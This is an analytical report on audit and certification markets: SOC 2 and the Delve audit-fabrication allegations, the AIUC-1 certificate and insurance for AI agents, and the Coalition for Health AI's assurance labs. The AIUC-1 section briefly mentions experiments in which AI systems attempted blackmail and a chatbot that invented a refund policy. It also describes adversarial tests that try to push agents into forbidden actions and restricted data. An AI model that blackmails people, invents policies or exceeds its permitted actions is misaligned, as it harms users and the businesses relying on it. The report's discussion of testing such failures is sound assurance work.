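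McKenzie attributes the later growth to companies requiring SOC 2 reports from their suppliers. A company that wants its own report often lists this requirement as one of its controls. It then asks every supplier, because that is easier to defend than deciding which suppliers matter. Purchasing software made this almost effortless by sending the requests automatically. McKenzie's own small company received a request a few weeks before the podcast, and he suspects that nobody at the client had consciously decided to send it.

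Here every vendor that gets a report also becomes a buyer that asks for reports, whereas buyers and vendors were separate groups in the worked example at the start. If each new company brings in two more, one company leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. If each brings in only 0.8 on average, 100 companies lead to just 400 more before the spread stops. Automatic requests could plausibly have moved SOC 2 from the second case to the first, though nobody seems to have measured this. The spread must eventually slow because many companies share the same suppliers.

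According to McKenzie, SOC 2 began as a concern of Fortune 500 companies and became a routine request to start-ups, even for a $15,000 trial with another start-up. Outsourcing also gave companies more suppliers to check. The Journal of Accountancy's *New opportunities for firms in SOC reporting* (2019) attributes the growing demand for accountants' services in this area to outsourcing.

### WebTrust with and without a gatekeeper

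The profession's reputation was not enough by itself, as the AICPA had found with an earlier product. In 1997, the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart launched WebTrust, a seal for online shops. A shop could display the seal after an accountant examined how it handled orders and protected customers' information. Few shops bought it because the examination was expensive, cheaper seals were available, and shoppers still bought from sites without a seal.

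A version of WebTrust for certificate authorities did much better. Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for the identity of websites, so that a browser can tell a bank's real site from an imitation. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities they trust, and a website that relies on any other authority triggers a warning. In the early 2000s Microsoft began requiring a WebTrust audit or an equivalent for a place on its list, and other browser makers adopted similar rules, so an authority without an audit could not sell a useful product.

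The same professional bodies owned both versions, and accountants did the audits for both. The main difference was that a few browser makers could exclude a certificate authority from nearly the whole market, while each online shopper could withhold only one purchase. The comparison is imperfect because certificate authorities are also fewer and sell something that depends entirely on trust. But it suggests that an auditor's credibility depends more on having a demanding buyer than on having a familiar name. The browser makers also did not pay for the audits they required, and neither do the large customers who ask for SOC 2 reports.

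### Software companies between the auditor and the client

Demand from start-ups created a market for cheap reports. Dozens of companies now sell software that helps a vendor prepare for SOC 2. The software can collect evidence automatically from the vendor's systems, which saves the auditor from sorting through screenshots. It can also supply standard policies and lists of controls. The software companies usually cannot sign a report, so many of them refer their customers to accounting firms.

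In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported experienced auditors' complaints about the SOC 2 business. Some software companies promised results in weeks or even hours, and some relied on networks of small accounting firms, a few with overseas operations. The auditors feared that a small number of accountants were signing huge numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, of the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from some firms would be "all exactly the same", except for the client's logo.

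These auditors were describing their cheaper competitors, so they had an interest in criticizing them. The software companies reply that they make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to smaller firms. Both could be right, and a customer who sees only the finished report will struggle to tell whether a low price reflects automation or skipped work.

Referrals also change who has influence over the auditor. Suppose an accounting firm has 200 clients that pay equal fees. Each provides 0.5% of its income, far below the 10% or 15% that raises concern in other professions. But if one software company referred 180 of those clients, it could take away 90% of the firm's income by recommending another auditor. The firm would still comply with a limit on income from any single client.

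The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published in April 2026, warns accountants about such arrangements. It lists exclusive or concentrated referrals, deadlines set by the software company, and packages in which the software company sets the price of the audit. It also lists contracts that make the auditor pay for access to evidence, and advertisements that guarantee a clean result. An auditor who cannot find adequate safeguards should decline the work. A week later, the AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) gave more detailed guidance.

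### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, sells software of this kind. It promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar checks in days. In July 2025 it raised $32 million, and SiliconANGLE's *Delve gets $32M to delve deeper into the world of agentic AI* (2025) reported that security chiefs of Fortune 500 companies were among the investors. Insight Partners, the lead investor, said in its announcement, *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*, that Delve had more than 500 customers.

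In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of those customers that Delve had publicly exposed a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports. It also alleged that Delve, not the auditors, was producing the reports. In March 2026, a former client, working with people from other client companies, published a long analysis of the leaked files. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them.

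The leak contained 575 text files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for a sentence about software that scans laptops and found it in 493. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. The shared sentences show only that the reports used a common template, though people have summarised the finding as 493 nearly identical reports. A common template would not be improper by itself, since companies that buy the same software may well adopt the same controls and describe them in the same words.

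The auditors' own findings are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, so each should have recorded separate tests of that client's controls. According to DeepDelver, all 259 contained the same tests and conclusions. In every one, the auditor wrote that the client's response to security incidents could not be tested "because there no security incidents", with the same word missing. Every report also listed a control about cyberattack insurance, followed by a conclusion about something else.

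All 259 reports also stated that the client had made no significant changes to its staff or their roles during the period, which DeepDelver gives as three months. If each client independently had a 95% chance of making no such change, the chance that none of them made one would be about one in 590,000. If each had a 99% chance, it would be about 7%, but so much stability seems unlikely among young and growing companies. The calculation suggests that nobody asked each client whether the statement was true, though it cannot show who wrote it.

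DeepDelver's most serious evidence concerns drafts that clients had not finished. Delve marked in yellow the parts a client had to supply, such as a short description of the company, a network diagram and a signature. Some of the leaked drafts still had these parts blank but already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion. An auditor can prepare standard wording in advance, but cannot honestly report test results before anyone has done the tests. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also reports the allegation that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended.

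DeepDelver also says that Delve's software offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, three invented security incidents for a practice exercise, and the same ten risks for every company. By this account, a web page advertising the client's security was available before the client had done any work, and it listed tests that the client never carried out. DeepDelver alleges that Delve marked training and security checks as complete for some employees who had missed them.

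Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 once the client mentioned a competitor. It also offered to include help with ISO 27001, another security standard, and 200 hours of testing by friendly hackers. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testing, it would have paid only $30 an hour, with nothing left for an auditor. DeepDelver says the client received an automated scan instead of the hackers' testing.

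Delve's salespeople repeatedly named Lovable, an AI coding company, and other fast-growing start-ups as customers. This helped quiet doubts at DeepDelver's company, which reasoned that a service good enough for Lovable must be doing something right. Assurance bodies hope for this effect when they recruit a famous adopter. But a company that receives a cheap and favourable report has little reason to complain about it, so its custom is weak evidence of the audit's quality.

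DeepDelver found that quite a few of the start-ups' large customers never opened the report and simply recorded that it existed. Other customers asked for the test results behind it, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it could not provide them. DeepDelver also admits that the company knew some of its statements were false and kept quiet. The admission makes the account more believable in one respect, because it embarrasses DeepDelver, but having kept quiet also gives the company a motive to blame Delve.

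### Delve's denial

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients after the leak that the anonymous email was false and their audit reports were valid. He said human error had exposed a document containing links to drafts. After the March article, Delve said that it does not issue reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It described the allegedly fake evidence as standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve gave the same explanation for the similarities between reports.

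On 3 April Kaushik and his co-founder, Selin Kocalar, called the affair a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video. They said the anonymous posts mixed invented claims with selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced that they were moving to other providers. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said it would continue to operate and offered its customers free new audits.

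Templates are a reasonable explanation for the shared descriptions and policies but a poor one for identical test results, especially results that appear in a draft before the client has described its system. Delve's best defence is that these were drafts, which an independent auditor could have corrected before signing. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed the same template without real checks. The auditors' working papers would help settle this, because a genuine examination should have left a record of what the auditor requested from each client, when it arrived and how the auditor tested it. Comparing the signed reports with the drafts would show how much the auditors changed.

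McKenzie finds the allegations credible, though he discloses that one of Delve's competitors used to advertise on his podcast. No court or regulator appears to have published a finding on the allegations.

### The AICPA's response

The AICPA has not publicly ruled on Delve either. Its April ethics guidance and later measures do not name the company. Pawlicki spoke only generally about software companies that had allegedly promised clean opinions and drafted reports for accountants who did no work. She said most SOC reports are done properly. A licensed accountant who signs a report without doing the work should expect a bad peer review, and someone who signs without a licence is breaking state law.

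Peer review could miss this kind of misconduct because a reviewer who examines one report from a template may find nothing wrong. The problem shows only when several reports are compared. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new instructions from May. Where there are warning signs, such as unrealistic deadlines, reviewers should select several engagements, often about five, and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work does not meet professional standards. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the reviewers of firms that perform SOC 2 work before their reviews began.

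Comparing five reports would have been enough to expose the pattern that DeepDelver describes, but outsiders could not easily have done so. SOC 2 reports are confidential, which protects details that could help an attacker, and each customer normally sees only its own suppliers' reports. People outside Delve and its auditors saw hundreds of reports together only after a leak.

The AICPA has authority only within the accounting profession. It can discipline its members, and state boards can take away an accountant's licence, but a software company has no such licence. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, an accountant's commentary on the case, Oliver argues that oversight has not kept pace and that the AICPA must police the use of its logo. The AICPA has considered a SOC Quality Center, which would give participating audit firms a badge of quality. The badge would face the same circular problem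 as any new certificate, because audit firms that compete on price would have little reason to earn it until customers asked for it.

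## AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents linked to insurance

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as answering customers, paying refunds or writing code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in July 2025 and compares it to SOC 2. Unlike SOC 2, AIUC-1 allows a company whose agent passes to buy insurance against the agent's mistakes.

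AIUC started with $15 million from investors, whereas SOC 2 had a profession's licences and ethics rules behind it from the start. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led the funding, and that a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic took part. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee. Another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had worked with insurers at McKinsey and then helped run METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. By September 2026 the company had raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*.

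The founders explained their choice of insurance on *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. Most existing policies do not mention AI, so a company whose agent leaks data can't be sure that its insurer will pay. Insurers have too few past claims to set a price, so AIUC offers them its test results as a substitute.

Test results can replace only part of the missing data. The expected yearly loss from an agent is the number of times something provokes it, multiplied by the chance that it then fails and by the cost of each failure. Suppose an agent fails 2% of AIUC's tests. Its expected loss is $10,000 if it faces 10,000 provocations a year and each failure costs $50, but $100,000 if it faces 100 provocations and each failure costs $50,000. The tests measure only the failure rate, and the real rate may be higher than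 2% if attackers are more inventive than the testers.

### What the criteria require

AIUC-1 has about 50 requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The society domain covers harm to people other than the vendor and customer, such as harm from cyberattacks carried out with the agent.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* (2026), addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises financial regulators, shows how the requirements work for an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The vendor must limit the agent to approved tools, cap the size or number of its transactions and record each tool it uses. Human approval of sensitive payments is optional. A tester then tries to get the agent to take forbidden actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job.

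AIUC bases its tests on a database of incidents. Kvist gives the example of an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. That incident led AIUC to check for invented statements that could cost money. The database also includes research findings, such as experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail.

It is less clear how far a vendor can satisfy the criteria with paperwork. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has also written about the weaknesses of SOC 2, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some safety and society requirements. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that documents are not enough for security, safety or reliability, but Mindgard sells the kind of testing that the standard calls for. Both could be right if some safety requirements call for testing and others only for documents. Neither suggests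 that testing is compulsory throughout the society domain, where the harm would fall on people who are not AIUC's customers.

AIUC revises the criteria every quarter, which at least addresses the complaint that standards change too slowly for AI. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents.

### How an agent gets certified

A vendor first decides which agent to submit. AIUC compares the agent with the requirements, estimates the work and quotes a price. Kvist confirmed that prices broadly run from five figures into six, depending partly on how much the agent can do. The vendor pays yearly for its own audit.

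Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the next steps, which usually take four to eight weeks. AIUC helps the vendor fix any gaps in its policies and technical safeguards. AIUC then tests the agent by attacking it. An outside audit firm, such as Schellman, examines the evidence that the vendor meets the requirements. Finally, AIUC reviews the results and issues a certificate valid for 12 months, during which it repeats the technical tests every quarter.

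| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | AIUC, with advice from companies and security leaders |
| Approving the auditors | AIUC |
| Choosing the agent and the auditor | The vendor |
| Helping the vendor fix gaps | AIUC |
| Attacking the agent with tests | AIUC |
| Gathering and judging other evidence | The auditor |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Arranging insurance | AIUC |
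| Paying insurance claims | A partner insurer |

The third and fourth steps of this process conflict, because AIUC helps a vendor build its safeguards and then tests them. Dattani said that one early client had only two or three employees and needed hands-on help implementing the required security measures. A tester who helped design a safeguard may overlook the same weaknesses when testing it, and will find it awkward to fail the client. Schellman says its own staff act only as assessors, never as consultants, and that this keeps their findings objective. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that people who review high-risk AI should be separate from those who develop it.

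### The first certified companies

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to get the certificate, according to Mindgard. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the company had also received the first policy by February 2026. The policy covers leaked data and financial losses caused by hallucinations, which are false statements the agent makes up.

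Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, announced its certification on 6 May. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) followed on 27 August and listed other certified companies, including Fin (the customer service agent of the software company Intercom), Harvey, Cursor and Lovable. The finance software company BlackLine joined them in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

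| Company | Certified | Known part in the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | By February 2026 | Technical contributor |
| Fieldguide | May 2026 | None known |
| Intercom (Fin) | By August 2026 | Founding technical contributor |
| Harvey, Cursor, Lovable | By August 2026 | None known |
| KPMG | August 2026 | Joined the advisory consortium when it certified |
| BlackLine | November 2026 | None known |

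AIUC therefore had to judge two of its own founding partners, ElevenLabs and Intercom. Kvist named three more founding contributors: the coding company Cognition, the image company Recraft and Ada, which makes customer service agents. Mindgard adds Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the automation company UiPath. It later describes Cisco and JPMorgan Chase as "signing up early", although it otherwise mentions only their advice on the standard. A buyer could make the same mistake and assume that an adviser has passed the audit.

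Dattani said that when a company AIUC certifies reports a safeguard that works well, AIUC may add it to the standard. This is a sensible way to learn in a new field, because these companies see attacks and failures that outsiders do not. It also means that a founding partner can turn its existing practice into a requirement for everyone.

The voice controls that AIUC added in January 2026 show the difficulty. They came shortly before the first insurance policy went to ElevenLabs, a voice company that had contributed to the standard. If ElevenLabs shaped the controls, it may have supplied expertise that AIUC lacked, favoured methods it already used, or both. Either way, more controls for voice agents would have lengthened the criteria without obviously weakening them. Drafts and comments from late 2025 would show what ElevenLabs proposed and whether AIUC dropped anything the company disliked.

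Lovable's name should reassure buyers less than it might, because Delve's salespeople had used it too. Lovable may still have a sound agent, and its AIUC-1 audit may well have been thorough.

### Auditors, security leaders and accountants

As a start-up, AIUC has little reputation of its own, so it has relied on the reputations of several established groups. Schellman became its first approved auditor on 3 February (Schellman, 2026). Schellman is one of the 50 largest American accounting firms and was the first firm that ANAB, an American accreditation body, approved to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, the British standards organisation, also audits for AIUC-1, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The accounting firm Sensiba announced its full accreditation on 4 November, after a provisional period (Sensiba, 2026).

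These firms bring trained auditors and reputations they would not want to lose. But their accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't extend to AIUC-1. Zeltser points out that AIUC accredits the AIUC-1 auditors, with no independent body above it. An auditor who criticised AIUC's testing would be criticising the company that lets it do this work. One advantage of AIUC's control is that it could remove a lenient auditor, making it harder for vendors to shop for one.

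AIUC's consortium of security leaders makes its standard appear to be in demand. The consortium had more than 60 members in February 2026 and more than 250 by August, though AIUC had widened its description of their employers from Fortune 500 to Fortune 1000 companies. Dattani mentioned people from JPMorgan Chase, the software company Confluent and Anthropic. Many members work for companies that buy agents and would suffer from weak criteria, which makes them safer advisers than the vendors. But a security chief can advise AIUC without their employer endorsing the standard or promising to buy only certified agents.

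According to Schellman's announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance, the law firm Orrick and the research organisation MITRE also helped to develop AIUC-1. The alliance's support helped SOC 2 in 2013, and many of the same security teams will recognise its name. The announcement does not explain what the alliance contributed, so its involvement is weak evidence about the quality of any particular requirement.

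AIUC gained its most valuable endorsement on 19 October 2026, when the AICPA, which owns SOC 2, became its partner. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations describe their joint product as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The product combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partnership gives AIUC access to a report that large customers already request and gives accountants a new service to sell.

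The partnership may also subject more of the audit work to the accountants' licensing and peer review rules. Those rules apply to accountants, though, and the dispute about AIUC's independence centres on its own tests and its insurance business.

KPMG has been certified against AIUC-1, joined the group that advises on its criteria, and created the possibility of what Dattani calls "a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG later audits other companies against AIUC-1, it will have been a certified company, an adviser and an auditor. The accounting firms behind SOC 2 combined only the last two roles.

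### Customers who ask for it

The consortium could solve AIUC's adoption problem if enough members made the certificate a condition of purchase. In the worked example at the start, one large buyer asking for a certificate from the first day was enough to tip the market. Schellman says large customers increasingly ask vendors about AI governance and offers AIUC-1 as an answer, but neither Schellman nor KPMG's announcement names a customer that insists on AIUC-1.

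Demand was uncertain at launch. Konrad (2025) found in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* that start-up founders had mixed reactions to the certificate. Zeltser later wrote that requests from buyers would be the clearest reason to get certified, but that early vendors could still use the certificate to start a conversation about security. Kvist said that some vendors want AIUC to test an agent inside one customer's own systems because this helps them win the contract. That suggests buyers want reassurance, though not necessarily this certificate. Until buyers name AIUC-1 in their contracts, many adopters are probably paying for a sales advantage.

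It would also help buyers to know how often agents fail. Mindgard says AIUC has not published what happens when a vendor fails a quarterly test, including how long the vendor has to fix the problem. Its discussion of failure gives no example of a company that lost the certificate. KPMG's agent went through more than 900 tests, and an executive told CFO Dive that they revealed no critical or major vulnerability. Readers cannot judge how hard those tests were without knowing how other agents did on them.

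AIUC seems to understand the value of such information. It urged the Financial Stability Board to publish at least one case in which a company restricted, delayed or rejected an AI system because the evidence was not good enough. A list of AIUC's own refusals and withdrawals, even without names, would provide similar information about AIUC-1.

### The criticism of AIUC's structure

According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. It writes the criteria, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Each certificate brings in a fee and creates a possible insurance customer, so criteria that few agents could meet would reduce both kinds of income.

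Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. AIUC differs from the agencies because it also wrote the standard and accredits the auditors, so vendors cannot yet get AIUC-1 from a rival certifier with an easier test. They can still choose another certificate or none, which puts some pressure on AIUC, as a young company, to be lenient.

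Zeltser also criticises AIUC-1 for letting vendors choose what the audit covers. At the time, it did not define "AI agent", so the vendor decided what counted as one and which one to submit. A company selling an agent that answers customers' questions and pays refunds could certify a version without the refund tool and still advertise a certified agent. A buyer who uses that tool would then have no evidence about the agent's riskiest part. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data the audit covered.

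KPMG's announcement correctly refers to a certified "AI capability" in the headline and identifies one platform, aIQ Capture, in the text. But KPMG also describes itself as the first of the four largest accounting firms to achieve certification, which could lead a hurried reader to conclude that AIUC had checked all of the firm's AI.

In July 2026 AIUC proposed that the Financial Stability Board define an agent as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. It also recommended that assessments cover the whole system around an agent, including its instructions, tools, permissions and human supervision. These proposals answer Zeltser's criticism well, but they were recommendations to regulators, and would protect AIUC-1's own buyers only if AIUC made vendors follow them.

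AIUC also disclosed in that document its commercial interest in third-party checks and said that a certificate does not guarantee safety. It added that relying on a few assurance providers could give many institutions the same false confidence.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

The founders' main reply to the conflict-of-interest charge is that lax certification would hurt them. Kvist said that the rating agency Moody's had little to lose from a bad rating except trust, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". If AIUC certifies dangerous agents, the insurance on them will lose money. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC also promised at its launch to tie the price and availability of cover to audit results, so that safer vendors would get better terms.

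But AIUC does not pay the claims. Dattani said that the company planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers hold the risk, and AIUC's pay depends partly on their profit. If losses are large, he said, AIUC earns much less or nothing. Mindgard similarly says that AIUC earns a commission on premiums and perhaps a further one when claims are low. It also says that media reports, which it does not identify, have named Beazley, a British insurer, as a partner.

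An invented example shows how much this matters. A vendor pays AIUC $50,000 a year for certification and pays $100,000 for insurance. AIUC keeps 15% of the premium, or $15,000. It also gets 20% of the insurer's profit across all its policies, so each extra dollar of claims costs AIUC 20 cents. The insurer starts to lose money on this vendor when expected claims exceed $85,000 a year. AIUC's income from the vendor is

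$50,000 + $15,000 + 0.2 × ($85,000 − expected claims)

which stays positive until expected claims reach $410,000. Between $85,000 and $410,000, the insurer would be better off without the vendor, but AIUC would still gain by certifying it.

The real terms may be stricter. If one bad year cost AIUC its commission on every policy, it would have much more reason to refuse a doubtful vendor. The insurers could also end the partnership, which Kvist said would put AIUC out of business. That threat is probably a stronger deterrent than losing commission, but it depends on insurers noticing lax certification in time.

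The insurers might not notice careless certification quickly. Suppose AIUC has 50 insured agents, and each has a 1% chance of causing a very large loss in a year. The chance of a year without any such loss is about 61%. If careless certification doubled the risk to 2% per agent, that chance would still be 36%. The insurers would therefore learn little from one good year, and AIUC could sign up many more vendors before the results became clear.

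The incentive also applies to only some of what AIUC certifies. Dattani said that nearly every valuable use of AI needs outside testing but that some do not need insurance. When a vendor buys only the certificate, AIUC loses some reputation but no commission after a failure. Insurance for leaked data and false statements also gives AIUC little financial reason to be strict about the society domain, because the policy might not pay for harms in that domain at all.

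The founders often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American organisation behind the UL safety mark on electrical goods. In Kvist's account, insurers funded it around 1900 because they were paying for houses burned down by new electrical wiring. It then wrote safety standards and tested products against them. AIUC also links testing to insurance, but it gets its money from investors and the vendors it tests, with insurers as partners. The insurers in Kvist's account had a much more direct reason to want strict tests, because they would lose money if the tests were too easy.

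AIUC could come closer to that model if its insurers paid for the tests or hired a second tester to repeat a sample of them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, which would likewise make insurers stake their own capital on the assessment of risk. Under AIUC's present arrangement, the partner insurers have the strongest financial reason to check whether its certificates predict fewer claims, and their records will eventually be the best test of the founders' argument.

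## Member coalitions: the Coalition for Health AI and the Appia Foundation

AIUC certified its first company within about seven months of its launch. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) and the Appia Foundation instead signed up famous organisations as members before either had anything to certify. Members give a new body their names, money and experts. But an organisation can join without having its own AI checked or asking its suppliers for a certificate, so a long membership list may do little to solve the adoption problem.

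### Who founded the Coalition for Health AI

CHAI is an American non-profit that develops guidance on using AI in medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* dates its founding to 2021, while Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* gives March 2022. Brian Anderson, a doctor who then worked at MITRE, was one of the founders. When the group relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024, CHAI (2024) named Anderson as chief executive and John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, as board chair.

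The founding partners listed by HIT Consultant (2024) include large hospital systems, such as Stanford Medicine and Yale New Haven Health, and four companies: Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft. Fierce Healthcare obtained an agreement in which founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million. It is unclear whether that was each system's pledge or the total. One start-up said that some start-ups shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee.

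Reader (2024) reported in Politico that 1,800 organisations, including more than 600 health systems, had signed up to CHAI by March 2024. Hospitals buy medical AI, so CHAI had recruited hundreds of potential anchor adopters.

### What the laboratories would have tested

In December 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" in the medical journal JAMA. The labs would test whether an AI model was fair, valid, effective and safe before a hospital bought it. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) adds that they would evaluate how models performed over time. Anderson wanted about 30 labs, spread across regions and populations.

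Testing medical AI in several places is useful because its alerts are less reliable where a disease is rarer. Suppose a model detects 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. In a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of its alerts are correct. In a clinic where 2% have it, only 16% are correct, even though the model's error rates are the same. Doctors at the clinic might soon learn to ignore it.

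CHAI would write the criteria and certify the laboratories that would test the models. The laboratories would be at member institutions such as Duke, Mayo and Stanford, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*. The laboratories could report their results on a "model card", a standard summary of facts such as a model's intended uses and target patients.

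CHAI released draft rules for the laboratories in October 2024, based on ISO 17025, the usual international standard for testing laboratories. Healthcare IT News' *CHAI* reports that the rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Anderson went further and told Healthcare Dive that CHAI would verify that laboratories had no financial connection to developers. Under a disclosure rule alone, a hospital could declare its shares in a developer and still test that developer's model.

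Neither version covered the people who wrote the tests. The draft took its testing metrics partly from CHAI's working groups. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* later reported roughly 15 groups, led by researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft. If companies had a similar role in 2024, a laboratory with no ties to Microsoft could still have tested Microsoft's model with a method Microsoft's staff helped choose.

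At a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations were still discussing who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay for testing and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

Charging developers would have created the usual conflict of interest, in which the company being audited pays its auditor. Charging hospitals would have given the laboratories a reason to be strict, but each hospital could have waited for another to pay. If a test costs $200,000 and is worth $20,000 to each of 50 hospitals, together they would gain $800,000 after paying for it, yet none would buy it alone. CHAI could have shared the cost through membership fees, but it doesn't seem to have settled on that.

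### The part played by federal officials

Staff from several federal agencies observed CHAI's early work. In 2024 two officials joined its board as nonvoting members: Micky Tripathi, who coordinated health technology policy at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Troy Tazbaz of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Both resigned that July. Tripathi cited a new post at HHS, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

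The government's intentions remained unclear. In September 2024, HHS deputy secretary Andrea Palm announced a national network of assurance laboratories. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs* called this a mistake, and Anderson said he did not know what the announcement meant. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump took office, HHS published an AI strategy that cited the JAMA proposal and suggested that new rules might support joint testing by public and private bodies.

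None of this made CHAI's tests compulsory, but a start-up could reasonably have expected them to become compulsory later. That is probably why a voluntary coalition with no working laboratory attracted so much opposition.

### Accusations that large members would control entry

Critics thought CHAI's large members would use the laboratories to keep out smaller competitors. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in health start-ups, argued that people from Google, Microsoft and Mayo dominated CHAI's leadership and would gain control over which AI products reached the market. In June 2024 Republican members of Congress warned the FDA against "outsourcing" its role to organisations that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* reports that four Republicans also asked Tripathi's office to withdraw its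 support for the laboratories.

In October 2025 the Trump administration's deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, repeated the charge in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They suggested that established technology companies and hospitals had built CHAI to undercut new competitors, and called its relationship with the previous administration "regulatory outsourcing". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called CHAI a cartel.

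The plan gave large members an opportunity to capture the scheme through criteria that were expensive to meet. A start-up might have had to show its model to a university hospital that was developing a similar one, and pay for tests that Google could easily afford. The draft rules required laboratories to protect developers' intellectual property, so CHAI evidently recognised part of the danger.

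There is much less evidence that anyone used the opportunity. The laboratories never opened, so no rejected start-up can show that a competitor treated it unfairly. The officials also exaggerated CHAI's power when they wrote that the previous administration had let it regulate start-ups. Its two federal board members could not vote, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* reports that O'Neill himself stressed that the group had no regulatory authority.

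Anderson answered in 2024 that smaller companies should join if they wanted a say in the standards, and that CHAI would fail if only universities and large technology companies led it. Halamka promised sliding-scale membership fees. After the officials' article, Anderson told OR Manager (2025) that CHAI brought people together to develop best practices and did not regulate anyone.

The invitation to join only partly answered O'Neill's complaint that start-ups might feel they had to join in order to compete. Low fees would not remove that pressure. Membership also doesn't guarantee influence, since a company with five employees can rarely spare one to lead a working group. Publishing votes and reserving board seats for small companies would have been a stronger reply.

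### How the laboratories ended

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the laboratory plan collapsed near the start of Trump's second term. One of the country's best-funded hospitals had told him it was already spending millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of AI models. Anderson concluded that doctors and nurses cared more about monitoring AI after installation than about testing it before purchase, and that the laboratories had been a misstep.

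In a manual dated April 2025, CHAI (2025) replaced the laboratories with "assurance resource" providers, but it did not announce the change until June. On 3 June, Anderson still told members that the laboratories were "not dead". According to the manual, CHAI certified the new providers so that developers could trust them, which is an odd emphasis because the scheme had started with hospitals' doubts about developers.

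CHAI's partnership with BeeKeeper AI, announced in May 2025, came closest to a laboratory. Two medical schools supplied patient records without names, and BeeKeeper ran different vendors' heart failure models on them in a secure system. This let someone other than the developer test a model. Most of the other providers, such as Signal1, sold software that hospitals could use to manage their own AI. Such software may be more useful to a hospital than a certificate, but it does not give outsiders an independent judgement of the AI.

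Signal1 signed its certification agreement in October 2025. About four months later, in February 2026, it told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had asked the providers to immediately stop calling themselves certified. CHAI described this as a move to a broader partner programme.

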